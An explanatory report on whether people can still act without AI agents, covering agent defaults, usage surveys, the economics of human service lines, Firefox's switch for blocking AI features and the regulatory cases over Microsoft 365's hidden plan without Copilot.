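# Keeping the option to act without AI agents

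## What makes acting without an AI agent a usable option

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a multi-step task on someone's behalf, such as buying groceries, booking a flight, writing code or answering a customer. Delegation means handing the agent the task and some of the choices within it. Non-delegation means doing the task oneself or having a person do it. Until a few years ago, people didn't need a word for non-delegation because everyone booked flights and disputed charges that way.

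Software makers, employers and public bodies now send a growing number of tasks through AI agents by default. Whether people can still ask for an alternative, and what they get if they do, depends partly on law and interface design. It also depends on money and practice, since a company may close a telephone line that too few customers use, and a person may forget how to do a job that software has done for years.

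In *Agentic AI and consumers*, the UK Competition and Markets Authority (2026) distinguishes agents from older software by their capacity to act. Traditional automation follows preset rules. A chatbot answers a question and leaves the follow-up to the user. An agent takes a goal, breaks it into steps, fetches data from other services and may make a payment at the end. The authority describes the change as a move from "using tools to delegating outcomes". The DRCF, a forum of four UK regulators that includes the authority, draws nearly the same contrast. The distinction is less clear in products such as ChatGPT, which began as a chatbot and now includes an agent.

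### One bill, three ways to dispute it

Suppose a household's internet bill goes up by $15 a month without explanation.

Someone who disputes a bill increase by hand has to notice it, find the contract, work out whether a promotional rate has ended, find the address for complaints, write to it, keep a copy and follow up on the reply. They can instead get help from a person, by calling the billing line or asking a relative who is good at this. The staff member on the billing line opens the account, explains the charge and may have the authority to refund it. The caller still has to notice the increase and decide whether to accept the company's offer.

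The third way is to have an agent do it. OpenAI presented its "always-on agents", called dots, in *Introducing dots* (September 2026). The first example in OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* (2 December 2026) is almost exactly this household's case. The dot detects an unexpected increase in an internet bill and looks for a better deal. In another example, the dot finds that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now sells for $300 less, checks the shop's price-match policy, and starts a refund request once the user approves. Сизов (2026) reports in *OpenAI розгортає агента Dots для ChatGPT Plus*, a Ukrainian news article, that a dot has its own virtual computer and a choice of more than 10,000 plug-ins. It can get the user's password from a password manager and log in to a website as the user, and for US subscribers to the Plus plan it can also pay. Users can watch its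 tasks in progress and stop any of them.

The user in the television example keeps the final say over the refund request, but the agent now does everything before that, including noticing the price drop, reading the policy and judging that the drop was worth a claim. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) notes in a brief on agents and conflicts of interest that some agents pause for approval before each action, while others run a whole workflow unsupervised. How much an agent does without approval is a design choice, and the user does not always make it.

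To act without an AI agent, people need to be able to do their own part and to reach a person at the company or office they are dealing with. Businesses already use agents to handle service requests and process refunds, according to the Competition and Markets Authority, so a customer who writes a complaint personally may still get an agent's reply.

### How an agent becomes the default

A default is what happens if the person makes no choice, and software makers set it by shipping a feature switched on. OpenAI turns dots on by default for ChatGPT Enterprise, so organisations on that plan get them without choosing to. Stanford HAI records that since early 2025, Amazon, Google, Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Meta and Microsoft have built their own agents into browsers and apps. An agent built into a browser is there before the user has a task for it.

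A workload can make AI the default at work even if nobody orders its use. For *Not everyone wants to use AI*, Bekele (2025) interviewed Noella Williams, a social media coordinator who objected to AI because of its environmental impact. She had to produce about 15 posts a day, and her employer encouraged her to use ChatGPT but did not formally require it. Williams said that "you could only keep up" with the output by using it. This is one person's account of one job, and ChatGPT was drafting copy rather than acting as an agent. But a quota set on the assumption that workers use agents would create the same pressure.

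In services, the company makes the choice for the customer by having an agent respond first and staff take over only later. In March 2026 the Competition and Markets Authority judged that most such agents worked within tight limits and that handovers to humans were common. That may not last. The DRCF's October statement, *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026), says that regulators are preparing for wider use of personal agents, which would mean agents acting for customers as well.

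Defaults matter because people tend to stay with whatever option is preset, which is called the default effect. Changing a setting takes effort, some people read the preset as a recommendation, and others never notice that they had a choice. This can happen even when the design isn't deceptive. The question of how many people will change a preset applies to Firefox, a web browser with a switch for turning off its AI features.

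A dark pattern is an interface design that tricks people into a choice they would not make if they saw the options plainly. Alex Hanna, a sociologist whom Bekele interviewed, said that AI integrations often use dark patterns. Bekele also cites a 2025 study by the design scholars Maudet, Beignon and Thibault, which found that companies give AI features the most valuable space on the screen and make them easy to trigger and difficult to deactivate. Giving a feature a prominent place is ordinary salesmanship, but an off switch that few people can find is harder to excuse. Enforcement over Microsoft 365 and its plan without the Copilot assistant is relevant to where acceptable promotion ends.

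### How many people use AI

About half of American adults use AI chatbots, and the share who use AI often is growing fast. Beyond that, poll results differ, sometimes by a lot.

Pew Research Center's *About a quarter of U.S. adults use chatbots daily* (2026) reports that in February, 51% of US adults did not use chatbots at all and 24% used them every day. Rainie and Anderson's *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026) found in May that 65% had used a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Edelman's *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* reports polling by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos, in which the share of adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Pew's 24% in February and Epoch's 8% in March cannot be measuring the same thing, so the rise within a single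 series is better evidence than any one level.

Weekly use of generative AI across six countries rose from 18% to 34% in a year, according to the Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2025* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports 1.2 billion weekly users of the company's products.

*40% of Americans would let AI agents act for them* (Rijo, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 7,675 US adults. Only 8% used agentic AI, while 18% thought agents were a good idea and 41% were unsure. The 40% in the title counts everyone who picked at least one task for an agent from a list. No single task came close to that share. For example, 12% would let an agent book a restaurant, 11% would let it buy groceries and 5% would let it buy a car. The public relations firm behind the survey sells help with getting brands into AI answers, so it has a reason to emphasize interest in agents.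 The survey took place three months before OpenAI launched dots, so the 8% figure is probably already out of date.

More people encounter AI by default than seek it out. Southern (2026), in *AI Chatbot Use Hits 49%, But Skepticism Stays High*, reports Pew's finding that 60% of US adults read AI Overviews, the summaries Google adds to search results unasked, while 49% use chatbots. Searching is an older and more common habit than using chatbots, which explains some of the gap.

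Of the US adults who do not use chatbots, 60% say the reason is lack of interest rather than lack of access or technical ability, according to The Next Web (2026). These uninterested non-users make up roughly three in ten of all US adults. They are the obvious group to want to act without AI agents, but not the only one. Most people in the survey that Rijo reports still want a human for health care and banking, and many of them presumably use AI for other things.

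### Formal options and usable ones

Kane (2026) argues in *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?* that many of the choices people have about their data are merely formal, existing only on paper or in a settings menu. A person can turn off location tracking in a social media app, but it stays on for the ride-hailing app. A person can also give up their smartphone altogether, but then they lose touch with much of their community. Kane calls such choices "false or incongruent". The essay is about data collection, but its argument applies fairly well to agents. An internet provider may print a postal address for disputes on every bill, but hardly anyone will write if a reply takes six weeks and the late fee arrives after two.

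The option to act without an AI agent is usable if it passes seven tests. The tests are this report's own, and no statute or technical standard lists them together. The examples are invented.

| Test | The option passes if | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | People can find it when they need it | The number for the billing line appears only on the fourth page of a help site |
| Price | It costs little or nothing extra | A provider charges $10 to speak to a person and nothing to use its agent |
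| Effort | It takes a reasonable amount of time and few extra steps | The agent settles a dispute in two minutes and the telephone queue lasts fifty |
| Quality | The result is about as good as the agent's | Telephone staff can refund $5 and the agent can refund $50 |
| Penalty | Choosing it costs the person nothing elsewhere | An employee who drafts letters unaided gets a lower performance rating |
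| Skill | The person doing the task still knows how | A customer can no longer tell which line of the bill is wrong |
| Durability | It will survive the next update, contract or budget | A software update switches the agent back on |

The seven tests have no numerical pass marks, and reasonable people will differ over how long a queue is too long. Passing six tests does not make up for failing the other one badly. For example, a free telephone line with expert staff is no use to a customer who cannot find the number. Price and penalty are easy to confuse. The price is what someone pays for the option itself, while a penalty is harm they suffer elsewhere for using it, such as to their job or credit score. If AI does the task better, the option fails on quality however well anyone runs it.

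Skill differs from the other requirements because nobody can restore it by changing a setting or passing a law. People can lack it through deskilling or never-skilling. Deskilling is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. For example, someone who argued with utility companies for twenty years might be unable to follow a tariff after letting an agent do it for five. Never-skilling is the failure to acquire an ability because a tool did the work during training, as with a 19-year-old who never learned to handle bills because an agent has always done it. Occasional practice might preserve the older person's ability, but the younger one would have to learn from the beginning. Both deskilling and never-skilling reduce unaided performance, which is how well a person does the task without AI. The evidence comes from doctors who perform colonoscopies and from experiments that take the AI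 away.

### Why one person's option depends on other people's choices

Someone who prefers to speak to a person can lose that option without changing anything about their own behaviour. A human service channel has costs that stay much the same however many people use it, such as premises, equipment, training and a rota that covers the opening hours. Call these F dollars a year. Each contact then adds c dollars for the staff member's time. With n contacts a year the channel costs F + cn in total, so each contact costs

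F/n + c.

In an illustrative case with F = $1,000,000 and c = $6, each contact costs $1 + $6 = $7 at 1,000,000 contacts a year. If agents take over all but 20,000 of them, each remaining contact costs $50 + $6 = $56, even though the callers have the same problems and staff spend the same time on each contact.

Every customer who leaves the channel passes their share of the fixed cost, F/n, to those who stay. In the example, that share is $1 when a million people call and $50 when 20,000 do, so each departure adds more to the others' costs as the number of callers falls. The company can respond by charging for calls, cutting the hours or closing the line. Charges and shorter hours drive more callers away, which raises the cost per contact again.

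The model is too pessimistic because F is not really fixed. A company can move to a smaller office or share a call centre with other firms, although it still needs at least one competent person on duty whenever the line is open. The model also leaves out who pays. If the company has a million customers and pays for all 20,000 contacts from general revenue, it spends $1,120,000 a year, or $1.12 per customer. That is a small sum, but most of the customers paying it will never ring.

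Trainees also depend on colleagues who still work without AI agents to learn how to do the job that way. When the last of these colleagues retires or starts using an agent, trainees lose the option of working without one.

There is little sign yet that people are abandoning human help on a large scale. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* (2026) cites June 2025 census data in which 4.5% of respondents said they had used AI instead of hiring a person. That still represents about 12 million people, and the figure predates the current personal agents. The shift may be further along inside companies. In a survey of more than 2,000 US adults, Epoch AI found that AI had replaced existing tasks for 27% of employed people who use it for work and created new tasks for 21%.

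### Why keep the option, and why not

Of the reasons to keep the option of acting without an agent, personal autonomy depends least on how good AI is. People have a claim to run parts of their own lives, even badly, however good AI becomes. Kane's model is informed consent in medical research, where participants learn a study's purpose and risks and, in nearly all studies, can withdraw at any time. Consent to an agent means little if people can no longer act without one. But this argument does not show that other customers should pay $1.12 a year to keep the option available.

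A fallback benefits everyone when agents make mistakes or services go down, including people who delegate everything, so they have more reason to pay for it. The Competition and Markets Authority warns that errors by an agent acting alone can be costly where they involve money, contracts or an interruption of service. A fallback also needs spare capacity, which a channel kept only for people who prefer it does not. The channel in the example handles about 55 contacts a day once it has shrunk to 20,000 a year. If the agents handling the other 980,000 fail, about 2,700 more people a day will need it, and a line sized for the few who prefer it would be overwhelmed on the first day.

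The remaining reason is the ability to correct AI while it is running. Human oversight means that a person monitors an AI system and can correct, override or stop it. A person who cannot do the task will struggle to see when the system has done it wrong. The authority's paper warns that consumers who delegate for a long time may defer too readily and become less able to scrutinise or step in. Among the users whom Rainie and Anderson surveyed, 39% said they were growing overly dependent on AI for answers, and 55% of all adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically. These answers show worry and do not measure anyone's skill. Correcting AI requires skill in whoever oversees it, and a bank could meet that need with a few dozen well-practised staff and no public telephone line. That would not help a customer who wants to talk to someone.

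The main argument against keeping the option is that it costs money and, where AI does the task better, gives people worse results. The financial cost is the $56 contact, but the worse results may matter more. Checking tariffs, switching providers and pursuing complaints takes time and confidence, and the authority points out that the households with least of either do worst under the present arrangement. An agent that checks every bill could help them more than a well-staffed telephone line they never ring. Opting out can also harm other people, as when a doctor prefers to work without an AI system that finds more disease and a patient's illness is missed.

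How far this argument applies depends on how well agents perform the task in question. In March 2026 the authority described the consumer benefits as potential and said they depended on agents being reliable. Reliability hardly matters for a restaurant booking, because the stakes are low. Removing the option to act without an agent is much harder to justify when mistakes have serious consequences and nobody has yet shown that agents make fewer mistakes than people do.

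## Firefox's switch for turning off AI features

Firefox is a web browser made by the Mozilla Corporation, which is owned by the non-profit Mozilla Foundation. About 200 million people use Firefox each month, but its market share is only slightly above 2%, far below that of Google's Chrome. In February 2026, Mozilla added a single switch that blocks the browser's generative AI features, which produce text or other content. About 1% of users have turned the switch on.

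Mozilla released the switch quickly because many of its users were angry. In mid-December 2025 the company's new chief executive, Anthony Enzor-DeMeo, announced that Firefox would "evolve into a modern AI browser" and promised in the same post that people could easily turn AI off. *New Mozilla CEO*, a blog post that collects reactions from that week, quotes a critic who wondered whether "easily" meant pressing a button on first run or searching through menus. At the time, users had to search through menus. One commenter listed eleven settings to change on about:config, a Firefox page for advanced users.

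Maruccia reported in *Firefox will add an AI "kill switch" after community pushback* that makers of smaller browsers took the opposite approach. The developers of Waterfox said it would include no large language models, and the developer of Pale Moon ruled out AI features for the near future. By 19 December, according to Techzine's *Mozilla tries to quell turmoil, promises AI ‘kill switch’*, Mozilla had promised one button to disable all new AI features, which its staff already called the kill switch. In *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both*, Enzor-DeMeo (2026) writes that he deserved the backlash and sped up the work, partly because he too was tired of seeing AI pop up everywhere.

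### What the switch blocks

The switch sits in a settings panel called AI Controls, which arrived in the desktop version of Firefox on 24 February. Mozilla's *AI controls are coming to Firefox* lists the five features it governed at launch:

- translation of web pages
- descriptions of images in PDF files
- suggested names and members for groups of tabs
- key points from a link before the user opens it
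- a sidebar for chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude

None of these is an AI agent, but Mozilla is moving toward offering one. Mozilla's *Choose the level of AI integration in your browser with Firefox* describes Smart Window, an assistant that can work with a user's open tabs and browsing history. In September it was still in beta, for English speakers in the US and Canada. In a TechRadar interview, *Striking the right balance starts with recognising that every user has different* (2026), Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, says he wants the browser to offer a personal agent, among other tools, over the next five years. The switch is supposed to block future generative features too, so someone who turned it on in 2026 should not encounter that agent unless they ask for it.

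Mozilla's help page *Block generative AI features with Firefox AI controls* defines three states for each feature. "Available" means the user sees the feature and can use it. "Enabled" means the user has opted in. "Blocked" removes the feature, its prompts and any AI model it has already downloaded. The main switch, "Block AI enhancements", blocks all the features at once, and users can then make exceptions. Mozilla promises that updates will not change these choices.

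The switch does not affect older machine learning that ranks or classifies things, browser extensions that call outside AI services, or anything a website does. For example, someone who blocks every AI feature in Firefox can still get an AI Overview at the top of their Google search results.

Users also disagree about whether Firefox's own features are on by default. In *Try out AI controls in Firefox (Nightly)*, a product manager posting as stef asked people to test an early version of the panel and got 139 replies. One user explained that an "Available" feature does not run or download its model until the user agrees. Another answered that "Available" was about as bad as "Enabled" because of the constant prompts. Firefox therefore shows the prompts by default but runs a feature only with the user's consent.

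### Whether translation counts as AI

Enzor-DeMeo reports that most people found translation useful, and that users were more likely to turn off features that felt closer to generative AI. He classes translation as machine learning, but his company's help page says Firefox uses generative AI to translate pages and lists translation first among the features the switch can block. He also writes that AI has "no agreed-upon definition".

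Enzor-DeMeo treats AI as generative if it creates new content. Translation is generative by that standard, because a model translating a French page into English writes new English text. Translation may not feel generative to readers because the meaning still comes from the original author.

Which features a user wants to block depends on why they want AI off. Someone worried about the energy use of data centres has little reason to block Firefox's translation, which runs on the user's own computer. Someone who objects to companies training models on other people's writing might block it anyway. A person learning French might block translation and keep the chatbot. A switch labelled "AI" groups features by the technique behind them, so it is a poor fit for non-delegation, which is about who does a task. The separate menu for each feature suits the language learner better, although users have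 to make more decisions.

### What the 1% counts

On 25 August 2026 Enzor-DeMeo wrote that in the months after the launch about 1% of users had turned AI off completely and 3% had turned off specific features. "Almost nobody used it," he concluded. The same figures had appeared in June in his interview with the technology site CNET, so they don't show whether use grew over the summer. Both The Next Web's *Firefox’s AI kill switch exists. Only 1% of users have flipped it* and PiunikaWeb (2026) treat the 3% as additional to the 1%. Out of 200 million users, that would be about 2 million who turned everything off and another 6 million who turned off specific features. It is unclear whether a user who turned on the main switch but made an exception for translation counts in the 1% or the 3%.

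The count probably misses some of the people who dislike AI most. Several forum users said they were leaving for other browsers, such as LibreWolf. Others have turned off telemetry, the usage data that Firefox sends to Mozilla, and one user pointed out that the count excludes them. If 5% of users have telemetry off and half of them block AI, the true share would be 0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 50%, or about 3.5%. The denominator is also uncertain, because PiunikaWeb says the 1% covers mobile and desktop, but Mozilla introduced the panel for desktop. If a quarter of the users in the count cannot reach the panel, the share among the rest is 1.3%. These corrections could multiply the figure several times, but it would still be small.

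A bigger problem is that the 1% is a poor measure of how many people browse without AI. The Next Web writes that the other 96% "left everything on", but a user whose features are all set to "Available" can ignore every prompt, use no AI and never open the settings. The 1% counts people who wanted the prompts to stop or wanted to be certain that AI was off.

### Three explanations for the low figure

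Perhaps most users are content with the AI features, or at least not annoyed enough to turn them off. The features are mild by 2026 standards, and translation is useful. Enzor-DeMeo warns against concluding that people love AI, and cites Pew's finding that 59% of US adults are not confident that US companies will develop and use AI responsibly. But people can distrust AI companies and still like having a page translated.

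Perhaps most users never saw the switch or never bothered with it. Turning it on takes only three steps, but the panel is in the settings, where many people never go, so the switch is more likely to fail the visibility test than any of the other six. Pew's figures imply that about three in ten US adults avoid chatbots because they aren't interested, and Firefox's 4% is far below that. However, the two groups are not the same, and people who don't want a chatbot don't necessarily want an off switch.

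Mozilla favors the view that users value having the switch even if they don't use it. Varma says that people "regularly tell us they value knowing the controls are there". But people who tell Mozilla this already know about the switch, so their comments show little about the millions who may not know it exists.

### What research on defaults suggests

Psychologists and economists give three reasons why people keep a preset. Changing it takes effort, it looks like a recommendation, and it becomes a reference point, so people judge the alternatives as gains or losses from what they already have. In Firefox the effort is small once a user has found the panel, and a recommendation from Mozilla may carry weight because people trust Mozilla more than they trust larger companies. People who have used Firefox for twenty years are used to a browser without AI, so their reference point probably works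 against it.

In *Choosing to search*, Chadd, Filiz-Ozbay and Ozbay tested a model in which the default raises the standard that any alternative has to meet. In their experiments, people who rejected the default and searched for something else were likely to find higher-ranked options. The few people who change a preset may therefore have chosen more carefully than those who keep it, but those who keep it wouldn't necessarily make the same choice if they looked at the alternatives.

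The best-known field evidence comes from pensions. Brigitte Madrian and Dennis Shea, in *The Power of Suggestion* (2001), studied a large US company that in 1998 began enrolling new employees in its retirement savings plan automatically, while letting them opt out. Of those hired under the new rule, 86% took part, compared with 49% of those hired the year before, who had to sign up themselves and had more time to do so. Many of the new employees also kept the preset contribution of 3% of pay and the preset fund, a combination few earlier hires had chosen. Madrian and Shea attributed this to inertia and to employees treating the default as investment advice.

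*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz et al., 2019) pooled 58 studies of defaults and found an average effect of 0.68 standard deviations, with wide variation between studies. As a rough guide, if half of people take an option when they have to ask for it, an effect of that size means about three-quarters take it when it is preset.

The same conversion gives a rough estimate of how many Firefox users might object to AI but leave the default unchanged. It treats each person's inclination to turn AI off as a point on a bell curve, and a change of preset as a shift of the whole curve. If 1% have AI off when it is preset to available, a shift of 0.68 standard deviations would raise that to about 5%. The pension study's effect, about 1.1 standard deviations, would raise it to about 11%. These estimates are crude because small errors matter a lot at the far end of the curve.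 They may also be too low, because the employees knew they had a pension plan, while many Firefox users may not know they have a switch.

Publication bias could make even these numbers too high. Journals prefer striking results, so published studies tend to overstate effects. Mertens and colleagues (2022) combined more than 400 results on nudges, meaning changes in how a choice is presented that leave every option open, and found an average effect of 0.43. Later that year, Maier and colleagues corrected the same data for missing studies, and the average fell to 0.04. An effect that small would raise Firefox's 1% to 1.1%.

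But the average covers reminders, labels and many other nudges besides defaults. Maier and colleagues also found large differences between studies, so some nudges may work well even if the typical one does nothing. For the group of nudges that includes defaults, their corrected evidence was inconclusive. The pension result comes from a company's own records and is far too large for selective publishing to explain. Defaults do affect what people choose, but the average of 0.68 is probably too high.

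### Experiments that could tell the explanations apart

Mozilla could learn much more by experiment than by counting clicks. It could make every new user choose at first launch, which one forum user suggested in a milder form. It could also block AI by default for a random half of new users, or tell a random half of existing users that the switch exists. The explanations predict different results:

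| If most users are | Choice at first launch | AI blocked by default for half | Half told about the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content with the AI features | Few turn AI off | Many in the blocked half turn features back on | Little changes |
| Unaware of the switch or not bothered | Many more than 1% turn AI off | Most people stay where Mozilla put them | More turn AI off |
| Glad to have the switch but not inclined to use it | Few turn AI off | Many in the blocked half turn features back on | Few turn AI off, but more trust Firefox or stay with it |

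A choice at first launch would separate neglect from the other two explanations, but it could not separate contentment from valuing the switch, because people leave AI on in both cases. Mozilla can separate those two only with the experiment in which it tells people about the switch, and only if it measures trust and how long people keep using Firefox as well as clicks.

Research on search engines suggests how such experiments might turn out. Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, ran an experiment with 2,354 desktop users in the US. Requiring people to choose a search engine barely increased the share of Microsoft's Bing. But when the researchers made Bing the default for Google users, many did not switch back, which is consistent with inattention. Google users who were paid to try Bing came to think better of it, and many wanted to keep using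 it. Since most people pick Google when asked but many stay with Bing when it is made their default, neither result alone is enough to tell what they want.

If Firefox users behave the same way, asking them to choose at first launch might barely change the 1%, while blocking AI by default might leave it off for a great many people. Trying the alternative seems to affect people's choices more than being asked about it. A fairer experiment would give people two weeks without the AI features and two weeks with them before asking them to choose.

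Mozilla's own experience makes active choice look more powerful. Since 2024, EU rules have required some companies to show users a menu of browsers. Varma says people have picked Firefox from these menus more than six million times in two years, and that these users are five times more likely to stay than people who find Firefox on their own. The menus may well have helped Firefox, a small rival whose name some people had forgotten. But people who pick Firefox from a menu may have liked it already, so we can't tell from the retention figure how much of the difference comes from being asked to choose.

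### What an unused switch is worth

Like insurance, an option can be worth having even if its owner never uses it. If a user thinks there is a one in twenty chance that a future AI feature will bother them enough that they would pay $20 to remove it, a switch is worth about $1 to them today. The switch also makes trying a new feature less risky, since the user can turn the feature off afterwards. Even users who have never heard of the switch may benefit, because Mozilla has more reason to keep its prompts bearable if annoyed users can block them all at once.

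This argument is weak because any company with a low opt-out rate could make it. If a company hid its off switch six menus deep, almost nobody would use it, and the company could still claim that customers value having the choice. The argument only works if people know the option exists, and Mozilla has published no figure for how many do.

Cost is less of a reason to drop Mozilla's switch than to close a staffed telephone line. The line becomes more expensive per call as callers leave, but a software setting costs almost the same whether two million or twenty million people use it. Most of the expense is engineers' time spent checking that each new feature works with the switch. A company short of money might still drop a setting that 1% of users touch, and only Mozilla's promise and the memory of what happened in December 2025 prevent that.

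### Apple, Google and Microsoft

Apple's arrangement is the closest to Firefox's. Apple groups its generative features under the name Apple Intelligence and gives them one switch in the phone's settings. In early 2025 it began turning them on by default on compatible devices. Switching Apple Intelligence off removes features such as the writing tools and notification summaries. Much as Mozilla does, Apple leaves older machine learning, such as autocorrect and face recognition in photos, unaffected by the switch.

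Google Search has offered much less control. In 2025 Google told users that AI Overviews were part of search and could not be turned off. After a search, users could select the "Web" filter, which shows only links. Adding a short code to the address that the browser uses for searches selects the filter automatically. One user on Mozilla's forum strongly recommended this method, and another said it did not work. Even if it works, few people will edit a search address, and everyone else has to select the filter after every search.

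Microsoft's Edge browser had no single switch for turning off AI features in 2025. Users could hide the Copilot button in one part of the settings and turn off the AI writing tool in another. Employers could block more through policies that apply to all their computers, but few home users know these policies exist. Enzor-DeMeo told CNET that Firefox differs from Microsoft, which makes Copilot a default on Windows desktops. Users of Microsoft's office software who didn't want to pay for Copilot had to find a different subscription plan.

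## Microsoft 365 and the plan without Copilot

Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, PowerPoint, Outlook and online storage. On 31 October 2024 Microsoft added Copilot, its AI assistant, to the home versions of the subscription in Australia and raised their prices. It kept a version without Copilot, called Classic, at the old price, but did not mention it in the blog post or the two emails that told subscribers about the change. A year later the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), the national consumer regulator, took Microsoft to court, alleging that it had misled about 2.7 million customers. The Federal Court has not yet decided the case.

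In Microsoft 365, Copilot drafts and edits documents, analyses data and does routine tasks, so it is closer to an assistant than an agent. But the case shows what can happen to an option without AI when the company loses money each time someone takes it. Each subscriber who found Classic cost Microsoft as much as A$60 a year, while Firefox's off switch costs Mozilla almost nothing per user.

### What a subscriber saw

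The ACCC illustrates its allegations with a subscriber who bought a year of the Personal plan for A$109 on 19 April 2024 and left automatic renewal on. In a blog post that October, Microsoft said prices would go up for existing subscribers at their next renewal.

This subscriber received the first email on 9 January 2025. Its heading was "Upcoming price change for your Microsoft 365 subscription", according to the ACCC's *Concise Statement* (2025), which opened the court case. Microsoft wrote that the price would rise to A$159 in April unless the subscriber cancelled or turned off recurring billing. If they continued, they would keep their storage and security and get "AI-powered features".

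The second email came on 13 April. It said Microsoft would charge A$159 unless the subscriber cancelled at least two days before the renewal date, which left four days to act. According to the ACCC, Microsoft's online store listed only the plans with Copilot. The subscription renewed at the new price on 19 April.

To find Classic, subscribers had to sign in to their Microsoft account, open the subscriptions section and select "Cancel subscription", which led to a page offering the plan. This took only a few clicks, but subscribers had to start cancelling a subscription they wanted to keep. Gina Cass-Gottlieb, who chairs the ACCC, said many people would not cancel lightly because the software is essential to them and has few substitutes. The ACCC learned where Classic was partly from customers' reports and forums such as Reddit.

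| Australian plan | Old price, still available as Classic | Price with Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| Personal, yearly | A$109 | A$159 |
| Personal, monthly | A$11 | A$16 |
| Family, yearly | A$139 | A$179 |
| Family, monthly | A$14 | A$18 |

Microsoft does not dispute the prices, the wording of the messages or the absence of Classic from them, but it disputes that the messages misled anyone. The ACCC also alleges that Microsoft hid Classic to increase the use of Copilot, knowing that many consumers were sceptical of it, but no court has tested that claim.

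### Why a company would hide a cheaper plan

A subscriber who sees both yearly Personal plans should pay for the one with Copilot only if Copilot is worth more than A$50 a year to them. A subscriber who doesn't know about Classic instead compares paying A$159 with losing Word and Excel. Someone who would pay A$200 for the office software and nothing for Copilot will therefore renew at A$159, although they would have chosen Classic if they had seen it.

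Bundling lets a company charge for AI without persuading each customer that the AI is worth the money. If all 2.7 million subscribers had yearly plans and renewed at the higher price, Microsoft would collect A$108 million to A$135 million more a year, depending on the mix of Personal and Family plans. Some subscribers would have chosen Copilot anyway, but if one in five would have switched to Classic had they known about it, customers would lose roughly A$22 million to A$27 million a year by not knowing.

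A higher price is not in itself evidence of deception. Microsoft says these were its first increases in Australia, apart from currency adjustments, since it introduced the plans in about 2013 and 2014. Averaged over that time, the price of the Personal plan rose by a little under 4% a year and that of the Family plan by a little over 2%. Microsoft could have raised the price of the old software by the same amount without adding AI, and there would have been little basis for objecting under consumer law.

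From January 2025, subscribers could also turn Copilot off, though they still paid for it. That setting is enough for someone who only wants to write without AI, but not for someone who objects to funding AI or can't spare the A$50.

### The apology and the defence

Ten days after the ACCC sued, Microsoft apologised. In *An apology to our Microsoft 365 subscribers in Australia*, Microsoft (2025) wrote that it could have been clearer about the plan without AI "with subscribers, not just to those who opted to cancel". It emailed customers to say they could keep their current plan, or switch to Classic by 31 December 2025 and get a refund of the price difference from their first renewal after 30 November 2024.

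iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle* put the possible cost at up to A$175 million. That is about what Microsoft would owe if all 2.7 million customers paid monthly for the Personal plan and claimed thirteen months at A$5, so the real bill was probably much smaller. The offer also had a default of its own: anyone who ignored the email kept Copilot, the higher price and no refund. The ACCC welcomed the offer but stressed that it was not a settlement, according to the law firm Maddocks' *Hidden Choices* (2025), and went on seeking penalties and redress.

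Microsoft is less apologetic in its defence. Maddocks' *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026) reports that the company, in its filing, calls delivering new features "the essence of a subscription software model". On this view, Copilot was an ordinary update and needed no separate consent. That may explain why Microsoft added Copilot, but the ACCC's complaint is about what Microsoft told people when it did.

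The more serious argument is that Classic was a retention offer, a discount for customers who are about to leave. It would get no further AI updates, and Microsoft planned to discontinue it. Companies often make such offers, which make money only if the customers who would have stayed anyway don't hear about them. If the court accepts this argument, Microsoft had no more duty to advertise Classic than a phone company has to advertise its discounts for customers who threaten to switch.

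There are two problems with this. Most retention offers are discounts on the product the customer already has, while Classic let people decline a change to it. Microsoft also didn't treat Classic as a secret in its other statements. The defence relies on a blog post and a support article from January 2025, which told existing subscribers that they could move to Classic for a limited time. If anyone with recurring billing could switch, Classic was not just for people who were cancelling. The January pages also came too late for subscribers who had already renewed.

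Microsoft also points out that both emails mentioned managing or cancelling the subscription. But a link about how to cancel gives readers no reason to expect a cheaper plan. Finally, Microsoft argues that its Australian subsidiary is only a reseller and should not be held responsible for messages that the US parent wrote. That could affect who pays, but not whether the emails were misleading.

Maddocks thinks Microsoft will have a difficult task. Its opinion deserves some weight because the firm advises businesses and is not a party to the case, but it is still a prediction.

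### Where the cases stand

The ACCC's case had no reported ruling, settlement or trial date by early December 2026. A Federal Court decision from November, Peters v Microsoft, is easy to mistake for a ruling in that case, but it concerned an unrelated private dispute and did not resolve any question about Classic. *Federal Court denies Australian Consumer Law claims against Microsoft* (Carolino, 2026) reports that a man lost a claim over statements in three emails.

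If the ACCC wins, the maximum penalty for each breach is A$50 million or three times the benefit Microsoft gained, whichever is greater. If the court cannot work out the benefit, it uses 30% of Microsoft's turnover during the breach instead of three times the benefit. In the illustration above, where one in five would have switched, three times a year's gain would be A$65 million to A$81 million. The court may set a much smaller penalty.

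The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened an investigation into Microsoft on 27 July 2026. From January 2025, Microsoft had given British subscribers Copilot free until their renewal date, then moved them to a more expensive plan unless they switched or cancelled. *UK regulator probes whether Microsoft misled 365 customers over Copilot price rises* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the yearly Personal price as £84.99 with Copilot and £59.99 for Classic. According to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA is examining whether customers got key information, including the price difference, before they had to decide. In December it was still gathering evidence and had made no finding, but it had promised an update by the end of the year.

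The CMA can impose a penalty more quickly than the ACCC, which has to persuade a judge. Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans* (2026) explains that the CMA can decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and fine it up to 10% of global turnover.

Italy opened a case a month before the UK did. The Italian Competition Authority (2026) suspects that Microsoft gave consumers the information in fragments and did not make the addition of Copilot clear enough. It also suspects that Microsoft put consumers on the more expensive plan by default. These are also suspicions rather than findings.

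### Hiding an option and presetting one

The three cases describe several designs that researchers would class as dark patterns. The emails allegedly presented only two options when there were three. Microsoft allegedly concealed the third option behind a button that people who wanted to keep the software had reason to avoid. The more expensive plan was also the default.

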